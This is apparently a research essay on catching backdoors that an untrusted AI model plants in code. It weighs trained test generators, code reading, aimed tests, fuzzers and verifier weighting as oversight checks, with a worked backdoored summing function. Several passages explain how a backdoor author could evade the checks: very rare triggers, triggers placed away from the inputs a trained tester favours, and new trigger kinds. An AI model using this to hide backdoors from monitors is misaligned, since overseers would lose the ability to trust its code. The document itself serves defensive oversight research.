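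The gains also levelled off. After the programmer trained against the tester, the share of programs the tester exposed fell from 62.6% to 37.5%. Further training of the tester raised it to only 44.7%, and a third round made no notable difference. Part of the fall is harmless, because a better programmer writes more correct programs, which no valid test can expose.

### Better answers or better aim?

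In *ATGEN*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained models to write tests aimed at specific programs, which get harder to break as the tester improves. When the tester breaks a program, the system asks GPT-4o-mini for more solutions to the same problem and looks for one that passes the tester's latest test but fails the human-written tests. The tester trains on that program next.

The evaluation compared ATGen with ordinary models and with UTGen, an earlier system from *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (2025) that was trained on tests for deliberately corrupted programs. Each model wrote a test for each of 911 wrong programs. A test succeeded only if its expected output was correct and the program failed it.

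| Model | Right answers | Faults exposed | Faults exposed, hardest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 26.6% | 14.4% | 7.6% |
| UTGen (7B) | 31.8% | 16.2% | 8.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 41.2% | 23.4% | 20.1% |
| ATGen (7B), without the harder programs | 71.6% | 34.0% | 18.4% |
| ATGen (7B) | 74.4% | 37.0% | 21.1% |

Training more than doubled the 7B model's success rate, but only 3 points of that gain came from the harder programs. The trained model's large lead over GPT-4-turbo nearly disappeared on the hardest third of the programs.

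Training improved the model's answers far more than its choice of inputs. Of the untrained model's tests with a right answer, 54% exposed the fault, compared with 50% for the trained model. This comparison is slightly unfair to the trained model, because the untrained one probably got its answers right mostly on easy problems. On the hardest third of problems, the figure rose from 27% to 31% with training. The hard part of catching a backdoor is usually finding an input that triggers it, so ATGen's overall score probably exaggerates how much its training would help.

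Li, Dai and colleagues improved the tester's choice of inputs by rewarding it directly. The share of inputs that made the program fail rose from 47% to 63%, but the share of right answers fell from 66% to 45%, because inputs that break programs often have answers that are hard to work out. The share of tests with both a program-breaking input and a right answer stayed at about 30%. An overseer with a separate oracle, such as a slow program, might still prefer this tester, because the overseer wouldn't need its answers.

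Without a separate oracle, even the fully trained model is too inaccurate. If 74.4% of its answers are right and its mistakes are independent, a set of five tests will flag 77% of clean programs.

### Rewarding inputs without knowing the answers

Code-A1, UTRL and ATGen all use correct programs to score the tester. The overseer needs correct programs only for the training problems, so old contest problems would be enough. But few other kinds of software come with a version known to be correct.

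*ACE* (Huang, Yu and Wei, 2026) scores the tester without using expected outputs. One model writes 16 programs for a problem and 16 inputs meant to break them. The system runs every program on every input and records whether the program finishes normally. An input counts as good if some programs fail on it and others don't, and as bad if none fail. If they all fail, the system discards the input because it is probably invalid.

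ACE counts only crashes, errors and runs that take too long as failures. The backdoored summing function does none of these on [418207, 600000], so the tester would get no credit for finding that input. An overseer could instead reward inputs on which programs return different outputs, but this brings back the problems of voting among unreliable programs.

ACE also relies partly on reference answers, because it uses stored tests to choose which programs to train on. The paper measures how well the model writes programs, not how many faults its inputs expose. Replacing the trained tester with random, untrained tests lowered the share of contest problems solved by about 4 points, so the training evidently made the inputs more useful.

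### Would the training carry over to planted triggers?

None of these papers tests its trained model on deliberate backdoors. However, training can't improve a blind tester's odds of hitting a randomly placed trigger, so UTRL's tester would do no better than a random generator against one.

Training could even make blind tests worse, because an author who expects the kinds of inputs a trained model writes will put the trigger elsewhere. In a sample of the inputs that ACE learned to write, about 30% were close to the problem's limits and another 24% had an unusual but legal format.

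Training has more room to improve aimed tests, because the code contains information about the trigger. But the skill needed may differ from the one a model learns from natural faults. An honest mistake is often a missing step, like the failure to skip repeated numbers, so the tester has to notice what the program doesn't do. To catch the backdoor in the summing function, the tester has to notice an extra step and work out which input activates it.

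Li, Dai and colleagues sampled many honest attempts at writing programs to find faults for training their tester. Asking GPT-4o-mini to write programs that were wrong on purpose but passed the tester's latest test would have been cheaper, but they warn that a tester trained on such programs might learn to detect artificial flaws instead of realistic ones. They didn't test this. If they are right, training on natural faults may also prepare a tester poorly for planted ones, although that doesn't follow automatically.

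A little indirect evidence suggests that some of the skill carries over between artificial and natural bugs, in both directions. UTGen was trained on deliberately corrupted programs, yet at 3B it exposed 12.3% of the natural faults in ATGen's test set, compared with 6.6% for an untrained model of that size. Its gain at 7B was only 2 points. Code-A1 was trained on a model's natural mistakes, and its 3B tester killed 7 points more of the artificial mutants than before training. But mutants are usually small slips that many inputs reveal, so this is weak evidence about a trigger that acts on one input in a million.

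Training on planted faults would at least be affordable. For *VeriScale* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote deliberately wrong programs to exploit gaps in formal specifications, which are precise statements of what a program must do. VeriScale expands a benchmark's tests rather than training a tester. It has a model write inputs, changes them at random, and uses the wrong programs to supply wrong outputs and to choose which tests to keep in a smaller set. The expansion multiplied the number of tests by more than 83 and cost $58.89 in model fees. GPT-5.5's score for writing code fell from 96.83% to 86.24% on the larger set.

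But rare triggers make training harder. Code-A1, UTRL and ATGen train the tester on differences in score between attempts at the same problem. If every attempt misses the trigger, the tester learns nothing about how to find it. Training would probably have to start with triggers that are common or easy to read in the code, then move to harder ones as the tester improves.

### An experiment that would settle it

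A researcher could compare a small model that gets no extra training with two copies of it, one trained on natural faults and the other on planted faults. Both copies should use the same problems, scoring rule and amount of training. The planted faults can come from a fixed collection, so nobody has to train a model to hide faults in code.

All three would then write the same number of aimed tests for new programs, some with honest bugs, some with backdoors and some clean. Random inputs should trigger the bugs and the backdoors equally often. Otherwise, a lower score on backdoors might mean only that their triggers were rarer. Some of the backdoors should also use new kinds of trigger and come from different authors than those in training, in case the third version has only learned to recognise one author's style.

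The researcher should record separately how often the tests hit the trigger, how often the tests' stated answers are right, and how many clean programs the tests flag. With 300 backdoored programs, a rise in the detection rate from 20% to 30% would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

If the second version caught more backdoors than the untrained one without flagging more clean programs, overseers could use methods like Code-A1 and ATGen unchanged. If only the third version improved, they would need a large and varied collection of planted faults. If it improved only on the kinds of trigger it was trained on, an untrusted model could evade it by using another kind.

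## Do tests and code reading catch different backdoors?

Programming contests provide a few real examples of planted faults that blind tests missed but that were plain to see in the code. Codeforces rewards contestants for breaking each other's programs, and some people submit programs with a deliberate fault, perhaps as bait. Sinha and colleagues found 21 of these while building REFUTE, their benchmark of wrong programs that are hard to break. Each contained inserted code that gave a wrong output only when one unlikely constant appeared in the input, much like the condition containing 418,207 in the summing function.

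A human expert found these 21 by reading 345 programs that had survived up to a minute of blind random tests. Sinha and colleagues describe the planted parts as "quite overt" and think a language model could do the same job if it had the expert's finds as examples.

This doesn't give a miss rate for the tests, because they had already found errors in 58 other programs, which Sinha and colleagues removed without reporting how many contained planted code. The tests missed every planted fault if none of the 58 did, and caught half if 21 did. The expert's detection rate is also unknown, because any planted fault that looked like an honest mistake would have stayed in the benchmark unnoticed. The expert also knew that every program was wrong, which an overseer wouldn't know.

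### Programmers who read and programmers who test

Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, compared code reading with testing by having 42 students and 32 professionals from NASA and a software contractor look for known faults. The four programs were 145 to 365 lines long and contained 34 faults in total. Most were mistakes the original programmers had made, and the researchers added some typical ones.

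Each participant used three methods, each on a different program. In code reading, they worked out what each small piece of code did, built up a description of the whole program and compared it with the specification. In blind testing, they saw only the specification. In the third method, they read the code and wrote inputs that would run every line. They did not see the specification until they judged the outputs.

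| | Reading | Blind tests | Tests to run every line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found per program, professionals | 5.09 | 4.47 | 3.25 |
| Faults found per hour, professionals | 3.3 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Interface faults found, everyone | 47% | 31% | 25% |
| Control faults found, everyone | 43% | 67% | 49% |

The professionals found the most faults by reading, although they had mainly used blind testing at work and believed it was the most effective method. The students did no better by reading than by blind testing. The programs had no comments, which made reading harder, but an overseer may want to remove an untrusted model's comments anyway.

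An interface fault is a wrong assumption in one part of a program about something outside that part. Readers found more of these, though six of the 13 were in a single program. A control fault sends the program down the wrong path for some input, for instance because a condition is wrong. The backdoor in the summing function is a control fault, the kind that blind testers found more often. But accidental control faults can be very easy to trigger, such as one in the experiment that printed a blank before the first word of almost any text.

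Two of the 34 faults were more like a backdoor, because a single value triggered each of them. One program used "z" to mark an empty buffer, so it ignored any line of text that began with "z". Another treated a record with the key "ZZZ" as the end of the file and ignored everything after it. A random three-letter key would have a 1 in 17,576 chance of triggering that fault. Basili and Selby classed both as interface faults, but they don't report how often people found each one.

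People also had trouble recognising wrong outputs. Their tests exposed 68% of the faults on average, but they noticed only 70% of those. The readers, who had all the code, still missed about half of the faults.

The professionals thought they had found 75% of the faults, but they had found 50%. The readers' estimates followed their real results fairly closely, while the blind testers' estimates were unrelated to theirs. A blind tester sees only the tests that ran, whereas a reader at least knows which parts of the code were hard to follow. The experiment can't show whether language models also judge their own results better when they read the code.

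Earlier experiments had given different results. *Repeatable Software Engineering Experiments for Comparing Defect-Detection Techniques* (Lott and Rombach, 1996) describes a 1976 experiment by Hetzel in which 39 people checked three programs, and those who read the code did worse than those who tested it. In 1978, Myers gave 59 IBM employees one short program with 15 faults. The methods he compared did not differ significantly in the number of faults found, but reviewing the code in teams of three took the most time per fault.

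Basili and Selby point out that the earlier experiments used other ways of reading. That may explain Myers's result, but Hetzel's readers built up a description from small pieces of code, as Basili and Selby's did. The choice of programs may also explain why the results differ, since it made a bigger difference in Hetzel's experiment than the choice of method. None of these results shows that reading is better in general. They also don't show how many faults a reader and a tester would both have missed, which an overseer who wants to combine the two needs to know.

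### Turning a suspicion into a test

A failing test gives the overseer an input that anyone can run again. If the oracle is right, the program is wrong, however innocent the code looks. Reading the code produces only a suspicion score, perhaps with a line number, and someone still has to check whether the code is harmful.

Another advantage of reading, Basili and Selby note, is that a reader who finds a fault already knows where it is, while a tester still has to search the code for the cause. Reading can also provide evidence of intent. A wrong sum could be an honest mistake, but it is hard to think of an honest reason for a condition that singles out 418,207.

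If the reader can name the suspicious condition, it can write an aimed test. For the summing function, this takes four steps:

1. The trusted model reads the code and reports that something unusual happens when the first integer is 418,207.
2. It writes a valid list that meets the condition, [418207, 600000], and a second list that just misses it, [418206, 600000].
3. Another copy of the model, which sees only the problem statement, works out the correct answers, 18,207 and 18,206.
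4. The overseer runs the function on both lists and uses a coverage tool to check that the suspicious line ran only for the first.

The function returns 18,208 and 18,206, so the first answer is wrong. The second list helps even if the overseer doesn't trust the model's arithmetic. The two lists differ by 1, so their sums should too, but the function's answers differ by 2.

The coverage check matters most when the test passes. If the suspicious line didn't run, the pass is no reason to suspect it less. If the line ran and the answer was still correct, the suspicion is weaker, though the line might still do harm in combination with something else.

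This takes two runs of the function, compared with about 3 million random tests for a 95% chance of hitting the trigger. In a more complicated program, the model may recognise a strange condition but fail to find an input that meets it. It can then give the line to a fuzzer or a symbolic execution tool as a target. If the condition depends on a one-way function, those tools will probably fail too, and the overseer will have only the suspicious line as evidence.

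In a 1995 experiment that Lott and Rombach describe, Kamsties and Lott gave students credit for locating a fault only if they had first observed a failure that it caused, since a student might otherwise have found the fault by chance. That is a fair way to score an experiment, but an overseer who ignored every suspicion that a test hadn't confirmed would let some backdoors through.

### Checking a thousand programs

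To see what an aimed test adds, suppose an overseer has 1,000 programs, 10 of them backdoored, and a reader who catches 80% of the backdoored programs but also flags 10% of the clean ones. The reader flags 8 backdoored programs and 99 clean ones, so only about 7% of the 107 flags are correct.

Now suppose the trusted model writes an aimed test for each flagged program, and 75% of the flagged programs with a backdoor fail their tests. So do 2% of the flagged clean programs, because the model sometimes gets the expected answer wrong.

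| | Backdoored | Clean | Share backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| All programs | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| Flagged by the reader | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| Flagged, and failed the aimed test | 6 | 2 | 75% |
| Flagged, but passed the aimed test | 2 | 97 | 2% |
| Not flagged | 2 | 891 | 0.2% |

The overseer can start with the 8 programs that failed, 6 of which contain a backdoor. That is a large improvement if a person has to investigate each program.

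But if the overseer then uses the 99 flagged programs that passed, the detection rate falls from 80% to 60%. Passing an aimed test lowers the chance that a flagged program contains a backdoor, but those 99 are still twice as likely to contain one as a program nobody has checked. The overseer would do better to have the trusted model rewrite them, or to discard them.

The aimed tests also can't catch the 2 backdoors the reader missed, because the model wrote tests only for programs the reader flagged. The overseer could catch those only with tests that don't depend on what the reader noticed, such as blind tests or a fuzzer run on all 1,000 programs.

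### When both checks miss the same backdoor

Suppose the overseer also runs blind tests that catch half of the backdoors, a very optimistic rate for rare triggers, and flags a program if the reader finds it suspicious or a test fails. The reader misses 20% of the backdoors and the tests miss 50%. If those misses are independent, 20% × 50% = 10% of the backdoors get past both checks, so together the checks catch 90%.

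The misses may well be related, however. Suppose the reader catches every backdoor in one half of the collection, group A, and misses 40% in the other half, group B. That is still 20% overall. The tests can miss 50% overall in several ways:

| | Tests miss in group A | Tests miss in group B | Both checks miss, overall | Combined detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group B is hard for the tests too | 20% | 80% | 16% | 84% |
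| Both groups are equally hard for the tests | 50% | 50% | 10% | 90% |
| Group B is easier for the tests | 80% | 20% | 4% | 96% |

In the first row, for example, 40% × 80% = 32% of the backdoors in group B get past both checks and none in group A do, so the two checks together miss 16% of all the backdoors. The reader's overall detection rate is the same in every row, and so is the tests', but adding the tests improves detection by as little as 4 points or as much as 16, depending on the row.

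An overseer therefore can't work out the combined rate from the two separate ones, and has to run both checks on the same set of planted backdoors and count how many get past both. The overseer should also count the extra false alarms. If the blind tests wrongly flag 2% of clean programs, independently of the reader, the combined false alarm rate rises from 10% to 11.8%.

Blind tests and readers may miss different faults. A blind test is more likely to catch a fault that many inputs trigger, while a reader is more likely to catch one that makes the code look strange. The planted Codeforces programs that survived random testing had rare triggers but strange code. An ordinary slip in a formula can be easy to overlook in the code but cause wrong output on half of all inputs.

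This helps less against a careful author, who can make the trigger so rare that blind tests miss practically every backdoor. The combined detection rate is then just the reader's 80%, though blind tests still catch honest bugs and careless backdoors. Both methods will probably miss a fault that acts on very few inputs and looks like an ordinary mistake. Many of the honest bugs in REFUTE fit that description, and models found failing inputs for few of its programs.

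Aimed tests are likely to miss the same backdoors as code reading, because both depend on the trusted model understanding the code. Claude Opus 4.6 saw the planted command in dnsmasq but took it for a normal feature, so it had no reason to aim a test at the command. Aimed tests are therefore mainly useful for sorting real alarms from false ones.

A coverage-guided fuzzer searches for inputs that reach even the conditions the reader saw and dismissed. If the trusted model has a good oracle, a fuzzer is therefore more likely than an aimed test to catch what the reader missed.

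### How much weight should each check get?

An overseer might check each program in several ways, such as a few readings with different prompts, a set of blind tests and a fuzzer. Weighting the results equally makes little sense if some checks are much more reliable than others.

Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, studied this problem for maths and reasoning questions. They had Llama 3.3 70B write many answers to each question and used 33 other models (*verifiers*), with 7 to 72 billion parameters, to score them. The verifiers varied widely in quality. When the researchers gave the better ones more weight, they picked a correct answer up to 11.2 percentage points more often than when they took a plain average.

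But the researchers set those weights using labels that showed which answers were correct. When they used only 1% of the labels, accuracy fell by 20.1% on average. Their system, Weaver, therefore estimates each verifier's accuracy mostly from how often the verifiers agree.

As a simplified example, suppose three verifiers are right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The first two are both right 72% of the time and both wrong 2% of the time, so they agree 74% of the time. By the same calculation, the first and third agree 58% of the time, and the second and third 56%. Someone who knows only these three agreement rates can calculate each verifier's accuracy, provided all three do better than chance.

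The calculation gives badly wrong results when verifiers share their mistakes. Suppose the second and third verifiers are copies of one model that is right 60% of the time, and they always give the same verdict. Each copy then agrees with the good verifier 58% of the time. The same equations now imply that the copies are always right and the good verifier is right only 58% of the time. An overseer who asks one trusted model for several readings and treats them as independent risks a milder form of this error.

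Weaver greatly raised the average score on the problems it was built for, to 87.7%, about the level of OpenAI's o3-mini, using only models with 70 billion parameters or fewer. But the wrong answers on those problems were honest errors, not attempts to get past the verifiers. If a well-hidden backdoor passes every check, a method that learns from agreement will count that agreement as evidence that the checks are reliable.

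Weaver's task was also easier, because it only had to choose the best of many answers. An overseer has to decide whether to accept a particular program, and may not have a clean alternative. Rare backdoors are a further difficulty, because Weaver estimates how many answers are correct from a sample with known answers, which is 1% of the data. For the thousand programs above, that sample would be 10 programs, and there is about a 90% chance that none of them would contain a backdoor.
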